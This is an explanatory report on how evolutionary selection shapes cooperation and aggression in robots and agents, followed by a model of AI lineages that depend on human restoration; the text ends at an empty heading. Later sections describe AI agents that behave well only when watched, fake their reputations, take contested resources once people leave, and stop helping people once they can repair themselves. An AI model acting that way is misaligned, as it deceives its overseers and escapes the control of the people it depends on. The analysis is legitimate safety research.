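# Evolutionary selection and the emergence of cooperative or aggressive behaviour in artificial agents

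## What it means to evolve an agent, and whom its behaviour is directed at

In artificial evolution, researchers start with a population of computer programs or robot controllers that differ at random, select and copy the ones that do well by some standard, make small changes to the copies, and repeat. A controller is the program, often a small neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who thought that intelligent machines might be too difficult for people to design directly. The first experiments on autonomous robots came much later, in the early 1990s.

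Selection of this kind can produce agents that help or attack one another. Its effect on how they treat people is much less clear, mostly because few of the experiments included people.

### One generation of a maze robot

Floreano and Keller describe a simple experiment that shows the whole cycle. The robot is small and round, with two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. The sensors feed eight input neurons, which connect to two output neurons, and each output neuron sets the speed and direction of one wheel. Each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly a sensor reading affects a wheel. Depending on the weights, the robot may swerve away from a nearby wall or drive straight into it. A string of bits, called the genome, encodes the weights.

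Each generation has 80 genomes, which are random in the first generation. Each genome controls a robot in a looping maze, and a formula scores how efficiently the robot moves. The experimenters keep the genomes with the highest scores and discard the rest. They pair the remaining genomes and combine bits from both parents to make each offspring (recombination), then alter a few bits at random (mutation). They then test the new genomes in the maze. A robot's weights stay fixed during its trial, so it learns nothing, and all the improvement comes from which genomes get copied. In fewer than 100 generations, most of the robots could drive round the maze without hitting anything.

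The scoring formula did not specify two of the behaviours that evolved. The robots could drive equally well in either direction, yet in all three independent populations the best ones drove with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that went the other way ran into corners more often and left fewer offspring. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed and stayed there through another 100 generations. When the experimenters forced them to go faster, they crashed because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late.

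So the formula was only part of what shaped these robots. The sensor layout and the refresh rate were also selection pressures, meaning features of the setting that make some heritable behaviours leave more copies than others. Roboticists often use "fitness" for the score, but in biology it means the number of copies or offspring that an agent can expect to leave, which is the sense that matters for questions about help and harm. In the maze, a higher score leads to more copies because the experimenters copy by score, but this is not always true in other set-ups.

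### Who gets to reproduce

Experimenters most commonly use a score they define to decide which agents reproduce. This gives them a good deal of control, but the agents will evolve whatever raises the score, including traits the experimenters did not intend.

Selection by survival doesn't require ranking the agents. The experimenter sets the rules of the world, and those rules determine which agents survive. Agents that run out of energy, or die of age or crowding, stop leaving copies, while the others can continue.

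Agents can also select partners themselves. In mate choice, they prefer some partners for reproduction over others. Mate choice and contests between rivals for mates together make up sexual selection, which is selection through differences in mating success. Mating without a preference between partners, as when a program pairs every robot with the nearest one, is not mate choice.

And humans can choose. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that draws branching figures, "biomorphs", from a handful of simple genes. A person looks at a set of mutated figures, picks the ones he or she finds pleasing, and lets those breed again. The person needs no formula and might be unable to write one down. Farmers have treated animals in much the same way for thousands of years. (Whether people breed today's AI models in this sense, or the models spread blindly by their own success at being copied,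 is a live dispute.)

Most experiments combine several of these rules, and the combination can go wrong. Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026), in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating*, simulated populations that began with 30 four-legged robots in a flat world 25 metres square. Each robot was first scored on walking alone. Then all the robots shared the space for a while, one rule determined the mating pairs, and another determined which robots died. When the death rule kept the top scorers, all 20 runs lasted to the end, ten with nearest-neighbour pairing and ten with random pairing. The best score was 4.9% higher with nearest-neighbour pairing, but with so few runs the difference could easily be luck. The comparison was also a weak test of nearness because the permitted pairing distance was larger than the world.

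In another set of runs, the robots could mate only inside small zones, and their chance of dying depended on their age. None of those 192 populations reached the planned 100 generations. In 182 of them the robots died out, and in the other ten they multiplied past the limit. The two sets of runs differed in more than the death rule, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. But an experimenter plainly has to arrange for a stable population, and in the stable runs the conventional score kept the population stable.

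### Robots that exchange genomes when they meet

In the maze experiment, the researchers or their program did all the copying. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) removed this central control in *Embodied Evolution*. They built eight physical robots, powered them through an electrified floor, and had the robots carry out evaluation, selection and reproduction among themselves. On a simple task, the evolved controllers did better than one designed by hand. This arrangement has been called embodied evolution ever since.

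In *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) describe the loop each robot runs. The robot senses and acts, and tracks its performance if it has a task. When another robot comes close, it sends out its own genome and stores the one it receives. When its time or energy runs out, it picks one or more parent genomes from its store, recombines or mutates them, and hands control of its body to the result. No new robot appears, because the "offspring" is a program that takes over an existing machine. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) defines its own, similar term more strictly, requiring reproduction to create new physical objects and selection to eliminate them.

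Mating in this loop is part of a robot's behaviour, so the genome influences how often it happens. A genome that makes its robot loiter where others pass by will be copied more often than one that makes its robot work hard alone in a far corner. Unless the robots give a lot of weight to task performance when they pick parents, loitering will spread, although no experimenter intended it. Bredeche and colleagues point out that selection pressure in these systems comes from the environment as well as from the task, and that the two can conflict. A task may be risky, or it may use up resources that the robots need to survive and mate. In some experiments with no task at all, robots have still evolved behaviour that keeps them running.

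A robot can meet many partners without choosing among them. If it does choose, it may exchange genomes only with certain robots, or exchange with all the robots it meets and then favour some of the stored genomes, such as those that arrived with a good performance record or those most similar to its own.

### Help, harm and their targets

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent, whether or not it harms the actor, as when two robots together push an object too heavy for either. Floreano and Keller use the word more narrowly, for acts that raise the fitness of both parties. Altruism raises another's fitness and lowers the actor's own, as when a robot signals the position of food and then has to compete with the robots it has attracted. Aggression is behaviour that harms another agent or threatens to. It has no common measure, so this report relies on each experiment's own count.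 In one pursuit experiment, a touch by the predator robot was enough to count as a catch.

These words describe the effects of behaviour, not the motives behind it. The altruistic robots in Floreano and Keller's examples had controllers with fewer than 15 neurons, so it would be odd to ask about their intentions.

An agent's behaviour may affect its kin or group members, other agents with no such tie, or humans, and which of these it affects matters a great deal. Floreano and Keller report an experiment that shows how much behaviour towards the first two can differ. Robots in groups of ten could push small tokens, which rewarded only the robot that pushed, or large tokens, which needed at least two robots and rewarded the whole group. Groups of unrelated robots specialised in small tokens. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones, even though this put the robots doing the pushing at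 a disadvantage. The arena and rewards were the same for both, but the groups differed in relatedness, which is how much more likely than average two agents are to share the same heritable variants. A clone that gains from another's effort passes on the same genome that produced the effort, while an unrelated robot passes on a different one.

A human passes on no part of a robot's genome, so robots cannot evolve to help people by this route. Helping a person can raise a robot's fitness only if people respond in ways that benefit the robot, such as copying it, repairing it, recharging it or leaving it intact. If people treat helpful and unhelpful robots alike, selection cannot favour the helpful ones. Even if the token experiment gave the same result many times, we would learn very little from it about how those robots would treat a person.

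A simpler problem is that evolution shapes agents' responses only to what they encounter. The maze robot will probably steer around a person's foot, since its sensors register a foot much as they register a wall. This is harmless but doesn't show consideration for the person, and a robot that evolved to push objects toward a target might just as readily push the foot. According to Floreano and Keller, a major issue in their field is that evolved agents often rely on peculiarities of the setting they evolved in and do badly where those are missing.

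Behaviour evolved among agents may still carry over to people. A controller that cannot tell a person from a member of its group would presumably treat both alike, whether cooperatively or aggressively. Researchers would have to test for this, and having people present is not enough. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (2026) describes *Vessels*, an artwork of 10 to 20 small robots that float on water and mix their code when they meet. Visitors often touch the robots, push them or even kick them. A kick affects evolution only if it changes which robots meet and whose code gets passed on. If it does, the visitors are part of the selection pressure, probably without knowing it.

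### An old question

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals and plants, and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He thought they would still treat people kindly, because they would need people to deliver their young, feed them and mend them, much as people need their livestock. He later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

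The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because people eat the sheep they depend on. Butler answered that machines could not eat us. Still, that kind of dependence protects the flock better than it protects any one sheep. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out another gap in the evolutionary argument in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They note that a line of AI systems may need human resources and yet gain no advantage over its competitors by benefiting humans. Butler allowed that the dependence might end if machines developed reproductive organs, though he considered machine courtship "very remote". His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant either that call or the argument before it.

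Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, considered the case in which the dependence ends. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their initial form, and that these would be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". They thought humans would at first modify the organisms' genomes for commercial purposes, benefiting both. Later the organisms might take over the modification and come to compete with people. Farmer and Belin worried most about military uses, because self-reproducing war machines might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to do it. They did not think hostility was inevitable, because they believed the forces that create artificial life would shape it, and so the purposes people first built it for would make a large difference.

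Both are forecasts, and neither is based on an experiment that evolved agents and then measured how they treated people. Butler relied on dependence, and Farmer and Belin on early human influence, but these assumptions about selection could be wrong. Which pressures favour help, which favour attack, and toward whom? Would repeating the same evolution from a different random start produce the same result, as it did for the three populations in the maze? And what experiment would show whether behaviour evolved among agents extends to the humans who made them?

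## Mathematical models of helping, fighting and choosing mates

Biologists worked out when selection favours helping and when it favours attacking long before anyone evolved robots. They developed their models for animals, but the algebra applies to any agents that leave copies which inherit their behaviour, including robots and programs. The models also make the question about humans fairly precise, because in each one a few quantities determine which behaviour spreads, and a person who affects none of them has no influence on what evolves.

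### Hamilton's rule

An agent that gives up some of its own offspring to help another should leave fewer copies of whatever made it helpful, so altruism ought to disappear. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, got round this by counting copies of the gene wherever they are, in the helper or in anyone it helps. A gene for helping can spread if the agents that receive the help carry it more often than the population at large, and if they gain enough. Biologists now write the condition as

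rb − c > 0

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

Suppose an animal loses one offspring by helping a full sibling, and the sibling has three more as a result. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so the sum is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2, and the gene spreads. Between half-siblings r is 1/4, so the same act gives 1/4 × 3 − 1 = −1/4, and the gene declines. Hamilton expressed this as a ratio of gain to loss, which must be greater than 2 for full siblings and greater than 4 for half-siblings. For a clone, r = 1, so any gain larger than the loss is enough. For an unrelated agent, r = 0, so the sum is −c however large the benefit.

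Lecture notes from Texas Tech University define relatedness, r, without reference to ancestry, as the difference between how often altruists receive help and how often non-altruists do. It is zero if altruists meet others at random in a very large population, and positive if they help relatives or favour those who have helped them before. The helper doesn't have to recognise anyone. The cloned robots that pushed large tokens could help whichever robot was nearby, since all their neighbours had the same genome.

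The same calculation applies to harm. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, calculated that an agent taking fitness from a relative must gain at least a fraction r of what the relative loses. If a full sibling loses ten units, the agent must gain at least five. If the victim is unrelated, any gain is enough, however much the victim loses.

Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), they agree that it works when the effects of helping simply add up. Often the effects don't add up. For example, when an object takes two robots to move, one robot's push achieves nothing without the other's. Van Veelen's version adds terms for such cases, each with its own benefit and its own kind of relatedness. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) describes another problem,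 which the extra terms don't solve. Researchers often estimate b and c by fitting a line to data on who reproduced, and the fitted values always agree with what happened, so they predict nothing. With robots, experimenters can set the costs and benefits in advance, and some have tested the rule that way.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Whether an agent benefits from fighting depends on how likely its opponent is to fight back, so the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace the mathematics of animal fights to a 1973 article by John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to know why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour or mix of behaviours that no rare alternative can displace once it is common, rather than accepting the common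 answer at the time that animals hold back for the good of the species.

The best-known model of this kind is the Hawk-Dove game. (It was not, strictly, the model in the 1973 article, though textbooks often present it as such.) Two agents want the same prize, worth V in fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and the loser of a fight pays a cost C. A dove never fights. It retreats from a hawk, and two doves settle the matter peacefully, each with an even chance of the prize. The average payoffs are:

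| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population, V the value of the prize and C the harm from an injury. A hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2, so a hawk earns (V − pC)/2 more than a dove. Hawks therefore increase when p is below V/C and decline when it is above. If V is less than C, the population settles at a hawk share of V/C.

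With V = 2 and C = 5, the stable share of hawks is 40%. At that share, a hawk earns −1.5 against another hawk and 2 against a dove, which averages 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.6. A dove earns nothing against hawks and 1 against doves, which also averages 0.6. If only 20% were hawks, a hawk would average 1.3 and a dove 0.8, so hawks would spread. In a population of only doves, each would earn 1, which is more than 0.6, but such a population can't last because a single hawk would earn 2.

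Hawks take over the population when the value of the prize (V) is greater than the harm from injury (C). The University of Kentucky's *Hawks & Doves* works through an example with V = 10 and C = 5, where hawks do better than doves however common they are. Once only hawks remain, they average 2.5 each, half the average in an all-dove population.

Raising the cost of injury makes fights rarer. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) let fighting ability evolve alongside behaviour and found that the hawk share multiplied by the cost of losing, C, stays equal to V, the value of the contested resource. With V = 2, doubling C from 5 to 10 halves the hawk share from 40% to 20%. Since a fight needs two hawks, the share of encounters that turn into fights drops from 16% to 4%.

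Leimar and McNamara conclude that deadly fighting evolves when the current prize is large compared with the offspring the loser could still have later. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, although they are probably relatives, because only one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. By the same reasoning, an experimenter who gives each robot a single chance to be copied, and lets robots fight over it, should expect dangerous fighting to evolve.

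### Rivals, choosers and coercion

Mates are often the prize in such fights, but agents can also gain matings in other ways. *The Peacock Fallacy* (Mendoza Straffon, 2021) lists the mechanisms and the traits each one favours. Contests between rivals favour size, strength, weapons and threats. Choice by mates favours attractive displays, or gifts of food, territory and nest sites. Coercion, where one animal forces another to mate, favours much the same traits as contests, along with others suited to force. Scrambles, where the first to find a mate succeeds, favour keen senses and fast movement over strength.

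We can therefore predict almost nothing about how aggressive a population will become from the fact that it is under sexual selection. Mate choice is a narrower category, but it doesn't guarantee gentleness either, because choosers may prefer the winners of fights. Contests also don't always evolve to be bloodier. Leimar and McNamara describe how weapons in many animal groups began as small, dangerous spikes and became large structures that rivals use to assess each other. Red deer stags roar at each other and walk side by side before they lock antlers, and many contests end before the stags fight.

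Rivals may even cooperate. *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* (Tognetti, Berticat and colleagues, 2012) gives two examples. Pairs of male lance-tailed manakins, a small tropical bird, sing and dance together to attract females. Dominant male chimpanzees let their allies mate more often in return for support in fights, so they cooperate with some animals while being aggressive toward others.

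### Fisher's runaway process

In 1930, the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained how mate choice can also push a trait far beyond anything useful. Suppose that some females prefer males with long tails, and that both the preference and the tail are heritable. These females mate with long-tailed males, so their young tend to inherit both genes, though sons express only the tail gene and daughters only the preference gene. Long-tailed males get more matings, which spreads the tail gene, and the preference gene spreads with it because the same animals carry both. As more females prefer long tails, having one becomes a bigger advantage.

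UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* provides a starting point for a numerical example. In a population of 100 males, half of them ornamented, and 100 females, half of them choosy, the 50 choosy females all mate with ornamented males. The other 50 females mate at random, so 25 mate with each kind of male. Ornamented males therefore average 3/2 matings each (75 among 50 males), while plain males average 1/2.

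If the two genes start out unconnected, every female has equally many young, and each offspring inherits each gene from either parent at random, then the ornament gene's share among the young rises from 50% to 62.5%, because three quarters of the matings have an ornamented father and half the mothers carry the gene. The preference gene stays at 50%, but 55% of the young with the ornament gene also carry it, compared with about 42% of the rest. In the next generation, ornamented males again get more than their share of matings, which raises the ornament gene to about 72%. Because these males now carry the preference gene more often than plain males do, the preference gene also rises, to 51.25%, even though choosy females have no more young than the others.

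With one gene for each trait, the process stops when every male has the ornament. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, note that two-gene models therefore can't show a true runaway. Russell Lande's model of 1981 can, because it treats the ornament and the preference as measurements affected by many genes. In each generation,

change in average ornament = ½Gβ

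change in average preference = ½Bβ

Here β is the net selection on the ornament, combining its benefit to mating with its harm to survival. G is the genetic variation in the ornament, and B measures how strongly the genes for ornament and preference are associated. If G = 1, B = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the ornament grows by 0.25 and the preference by 0.1. The stronger preference then raises β, while the larger ornament lowers it because more males die. If B is large enough relative to G, the first effect outweighs the second and both traits grow at increasing speed. Below that threshold, the population reaches a stable equilibrium. The threshold depends on how harshly survival selection acts and on the type and strength of preference.

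Lande assumed that choosing a mate doesn't lower the female's fitness. If it does, the population may settle at a point with no ornament and no preference. In *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) found that direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mead and Arnold think populations in nature may usually settle down. Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* quotes a long passage from Fisher's book in which he expected every runaway to reach a limit eventually.

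The equations for Fisher's runaway process are the same whatever the trait is. The "ornament" could be a habit of sharing food or of attacking rivals, and if mates preferred it, it could become increasingly exaggerated over generations, as a tail can. The two habits would affect survival differently, but the process does not inherently favour kindness.

### Costly signals

The biologist Amotz Zahavi explained extravagant traits differently, with his handicap principle. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes the bird slower and easier for predators to see. Zahavi argued that peahens prefer large tails because only a healthy male can grow one and still survive.

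A display is a reliable sign of strength only if it reduces a weak male's fitness more than a strong male's. Suppose that being chosen adds 3 units of fitness, and that displaying lowers a strong male's fitness by 1 and a weak male's by 4. The strong male gains 2 overall by displaying and the weak male loses 1, so only strong males display and females can rely on the signal. If displaying lowered both males' fitness by 1, both would display and females couldn't tell them apart by it. This mechanism can work together with Fisher's process, which doesn't require the ornament to be a sign of anything. Heywood (1989), in *Sexual selection by the handicap mechanism*, found that where no runaway occurs, even a small extra advantage to choosy females is enough to keep ornament and preference evolving.

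Costly signals occur in fights as well as in courtship. A red deer's roar is a fairly reliable sign of its size or strength, and a rival that hears it may back off, which spares both an injury. An expensive gift might likewise show that the giver has plenty to spare. Digital organisms have also evolved displays, but researchers have to check case by case whether a display is honest. The evidence is mixed even for the peacock's tail. Mendoza Straffon cites research suggesting that it may have evolved as a weapon in contests between males and may not be correlated with mating success.

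### Helping in order to be chosen

The models do favour helping when agents choose partners for purposes other than mating. If others pick the most helpful agents to work with or to help in turn, agents may compete to be more helpful than their rivals, which biologists call competitive altruism. Tognetti and colleagues give the example of Ache hunters in Paraguay, where those who share more food receive more when times are hard.

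*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes a simple simulation of 10,000 agents in groups of 100. Helping another agent lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2. Everyone could see whether an agent had helped or refused on its last turn. Agents inherited rules for whom to help, ranging from everybody to nobody, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring.

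The agents cooperated only about 52% of the time when they were paired at random. A helpful agent that met a selfish one had to either damage its own reputation by refusing to help or reward selfishness by helping. Roberts then let helpful agents search the group for a recipient with a good record, and cooperation rose to 96%, even when the simulation began with no agents willing to help.

The ability to choose was built into those runs. In the more telling test, choosiness could evolve as a separate heritable trait. About half the agents became choosy, and cooperation averaged almost 88%, with occasional invasions by selfish agents. Roberts also penalised agents for rejecting partners. Cooperation was still 80% when each rejection halved an agent's chance of interacting at all, and 72% when each rejection cut that chance to a tenth.

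These agents chose whom to help, not whom to mate with. Agents with a good reputation received help, which let them have more offspring. The agents also had accurate information about each other, which is a strong assumption. If they knew less about each other, an agent that could fake its record or behave well only when watched would have an advantage. The effect also depends on agents having some choice, since cooperation fell to 71% in groups of four.

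### Miller's argument about human kindness

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that mate choice helped to make humans kind. Mendoza Straffon groups Miller's view that altruism is a courtship display, like the peacock's tail, with similar claims about humour, music and art. Generosity takes resources, so a prospective mate can use it to judge the giver. *To help or punish in the face of unfairness* (Ferguson, Quigley and colleagues, 2019) draws on a version by Miller and Peter Todd in which people judge mates on several traits together, including kindness and generosity.

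Some experiments fit this. Tognetti and colleagues had 69 groups of four people in rural Senegal play a game with rice. In each of five rounds, every player got 200 grams and divided it between a private box and a common one. The experimenters doubled the common rice and shared it equally, so a player who put in a gram got only half a gram back. Strangers of the same or the opposite sex watched each decision and afterwards invited the player to give some rice to the village school. The observers' sex affected both kinds of giving. Tognetti and colleagues concluded that sexual selection acts mainly on men's cooperation, while women's depends more on other social pressures.

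Ferguson and colleagues added the option of punishment. Their participants considered a case where one person had treated another unfairly, and a third party could compensate the victim, punish the offender, do both or do neither. Undergraduate men in a romantic frame of mind preferred to compensate, or to compensate and punish. Undergraduate women found men who did either of these the most attractive, so punishment was acceptable to them as long as the victim was also compensated. These findings concern present-day preferences, mostly those of students, and do not show what shaped human evolution.

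Mendoza Straffon's main objection is that people seem to choose mates for direct benefits, such as food, protection and help with children, rather than for good genes. Good hunters in foraging societies often have more children than other men, but their children don't survive noticeably better. This counts against the comparison with the peacock, but less against the broader idea that mate choice favoured kindness, because a kind partner is presumably also a useful one. A more serious problem is that in many societies marriages have been arranged by parents and relatives, who tend to value hard work and a good family. If this practice is old enough, individual taste in mates may have had little effect on human character.

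### An outsider among the agents

When evolving agents interact with a person who is unrelated to them and can't be their mate, kinship can't favour helping the person, because r is zero, but it doesn't restrain harm either. As far as kinship goes, harming the person will spread if it brings the agent even a small gain, but not if it takes effort and brings nothing.

Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* warns that the Hawk-Dove game does not model competition between two species, so V/C can't be read as the share of robots that would fight a human. The game's logic still applies when a robot and a person compete for something such as a power socket. If the person always gives way, a hawkish robot always gets the socket without a fight. If the person can disable the robot, and a disabled robot leaves no copies, backing down may evolve. But a robot that backs down is only avoiding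 being disabled, and it might well take the socket once the person has left.

When two separate groups play the hawk–dove game, one tends to fight and the other to give way. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had human players compete for continuous payoffs over periods of 120 seconds. The players came close to the predicted mix of hawks and doves when matched within a single population, but moved toward one side fighting and the other giving way when matched across two. Theory usually predicts this split, though Arigapudi (2025), in *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, shows that a mix can be stable if players choose strategies by trying them out a few times. Auger, Bravo de la Parra and Sánchez (2001) found that more harmful fights between two populations favour hawks in the one that inflicts more injuries and doves in the other. If people and artificial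 agents were the two populations, the danger of fighting would therefore protect people only while they could do more damage than the agents.

If the agents preferred mates that were kind to people, mate choice could favour that kindness, and runaway selection could then strengthen both the kindness and the preference. The same could happen with a preference for mates that attack people, and neither Fisher's nor Zahavi's reasoning gives a reason to expect one preference over the other.

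Partner choice is more promising, because the chooser doesn't have to be a relative, a mate or even the same species. Leimar and McNamara describe "biological markets" in which plants feed ants that protect them, and cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish. The cleaners prefer to eat their clients' skin mucus, but a client that is bitten may leave or chase the cleaner. A person who can switch to another agent is in a similar position to the client, provided that the switch affects which agents get copied, as it would for a lineage of AI models that depends on human help.

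The remaining possibility is that agents' kindness to their own kind carries over to people because the agents don't distinguish between the two. Herring gulls do something similar. Hamilton cites observations that parents accept strange chicks for two or three days after their own have hatched, but drive strange chicks away by the end of the first week. He suggests that gulls learn to tell chicks apart at about the age when chicks begin to wander, since before then a parent rarely feeds the wrong one. Observations of terns fit this explanation. Noddies, which nest in trees, don't recognise their young at any age, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise theirs within four days.

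Agents that evolved without people around would have faced no selection pressure to make such a distinction. If people then regularly lowered the agents' fitness, selection would favour agents that could tell the difference.

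## A mathematical model of AI lineages that depend on human help

The models so far don't include people, so we can only guess how human reactions would affect the number of copies an agent leaves. Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology include those reactions in a model where a human population and an AI population each affect how fast the other grows. They use it to examine Butler's idea that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. In the model, dependence can favour kindness, but only if people give more help to the AI systems that benefit them than to others, and seldom confuse the two.

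### Aligned and self-directed actions

Each individual in the AI population is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as the copies of one company's family of AI models, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year.

An instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, that it can use to create more instances. In each generation, it either puts everything it earns into replication (the self-directed action) or spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, and so leaves fewer copies (the aligned action). "Alignment" usually means that an AI system's goals or behaviour match what people want, but here it refers only to behaviour, whether or not the instance has goals. Each lineage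 has a heritable aligned share, f, which is the probability that an instance takes the aligned action. If f is 0.2, about a fifth of the instances in a large lineage help people in each generation.

Most generations are normal, but with probability p a failure hits all instances at once. The failure might be a flaw in shared software, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then leave copies only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s is their targeting accuracy. At s = 1 they restore only aligned instances, and at s = 1/2 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

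### Why selection favours some insurance

Suppose that targeting is perfect, lineages can't restore themselves, p = 0.02 and c = 0.1. A lineage that never helps people leaves the most copies in a normal generation, and 98% of generations are normal. But nobody restores it after a failure, so the first failure ends it.

The average number of copies per generation therefore does not reliably predict which lineage grows largest. Copies make further copies, so a lineage's size is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each generation, and a single factor of zero ends the lineage. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many generations, the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth almost certainly outgrows the others, so selection maximises this expected logarithm.

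Helping people slows a lineage's growth in ordinary generations but protects it when failures occur, so a lineage can help too little or too much. Over 100 generations with two failures, a lineage that helps 20% of the time ends up about 3.6 times as large as one that helps 5% of the time, about 3.4 times as large as one that helps half the time, and nearly 170 times as large as one that always helps.

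Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a simpler example of the same principle in *Alignment by Socialization*. People reward finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage whose copies all do this disappears the first time people reward conduct. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

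This works only because all the copies face the same risk. If each copy's risk were independent, some would always succeed, and the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. If the risk is common to all copies in half of the generations, the best share for the task is 88%.

### The optimal aligned share

When people restore instances after failures but give no rewards in normal times, the expected log growth of Lo and Zhao's lineage is

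p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f r hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Here m is the number of copies a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. After a failure, human restoration adds hH copies for each instance that receives it, and the lineage's own repairs add hA copies for every instance. The targeting coefficient r equals 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of human restoration and a self-directed instance's.

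With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the part that depends on f is p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc). It peaks where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c. For any targeting accuracy above 1/2, the same calculation gives

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1.

The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are more frequent and falls when helping takes more resources. The term with 1 − s is a deduction for human error, because self-directed instances that people restore by mistake get the protection without helping. The term with hA/hH is a deduction for self-repair, which protects a lineage whether or not it has helped anyone.

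With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the aligned share is 20% if targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot repair itself. If people target with 95% accuracy, r is 0.9 and errors reduce the share by 0.98 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.054, to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself at a tenth of human capacity, the share falls by another 0.98 × 0.1/0.9, to about 4%.

Even with no self-repair, the aligned share is zero unless targeting accuracy exceeds about 85.5%. This is a demanding threshold, since restoring instances at random would give 50%. At 95% accuracy, selection favours giving people no help once the lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches about 13% of human capacity. With perfect accuracy, this happens at about 20%, so alignment disappears long before AI systems can repair themselves as well as people can repair them.

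### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward instances when nothing has gone wrong, for example with more data, hardware or capital. Let B be the extra copies a reward pays for, as a fraction of the normal number. If people reward the two kinds of instance with the same accuracy as before, an aligned instance gains rB more than a self-directed one on average. Selection favours full alignment when

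rB ≥ c

because helping then pays for itself in normal generations and still brings extra protection in failures.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with human targeting in place of relatedness. At s = 1/2, r is zero and no reward helps, however large, just as a large benefit to an unrelated animal doesn't help a gene for altruism spread. At 95% accuracy and c = 0.1, a reward of about 11% of the normal yield is enough to raise the aligned share from 15% to 100%. A 5% reward raises it only to about 31%. Regular rewards are therefore much more effective than rescue after rare failures, provided people give them to the right instances.

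A general benefit to humanity doesn't count as such a reward. If one lineage helps people become richer and they build more data centres for AI of every kind, its competitors gain as much as it does, but only the helpful lineage has given up resources. With c = 0.1, a lineage that always helps loses 10% relative to a self-directed rival in every normal generation, however much richer people become.

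### How AI lineages could stop needing people

A lineage might invest some of its earnings in its own ability to recover. Each unit of earnings spent on helping people yields r × hH/c extra copies after a failure, which is 9 when s = 0.95, c = 0.1 and hH = 1. Selection favours spending only on help if a unit invested in self-repair yields fewer than 9 extra copies, and only on self-repair if it yields more. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore take the aligned share from about 15% straight to zero. The decline is gradual only if self-repair improves without the lineage investing in it.

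Dependence can also fade without any new technology, because a growing AI population has to share the help people can give. Suppose self-repair starts at 1% of the human capacity available per instance, so that the aligned share is a little over 13%. If the AI population then grows about thirteenfold while total human capacity stays the same, the aligned share falls to zero.

The loss of alignment is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, failures eventually shrink the population, so each remaining instance gets more help and alignment may return. In one simulated run, alignment disappeared during long stretches without failures and came back each time failures had reduced the population.

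How much this dilution matters depends on the kind of failure. A repair to shared software serves every copy, however many there are, and Lo and Zhao treat restoration that way elsewhere in the paper. Replacement hardware does not serve every copy in this way.

### How people could stop targeting their help

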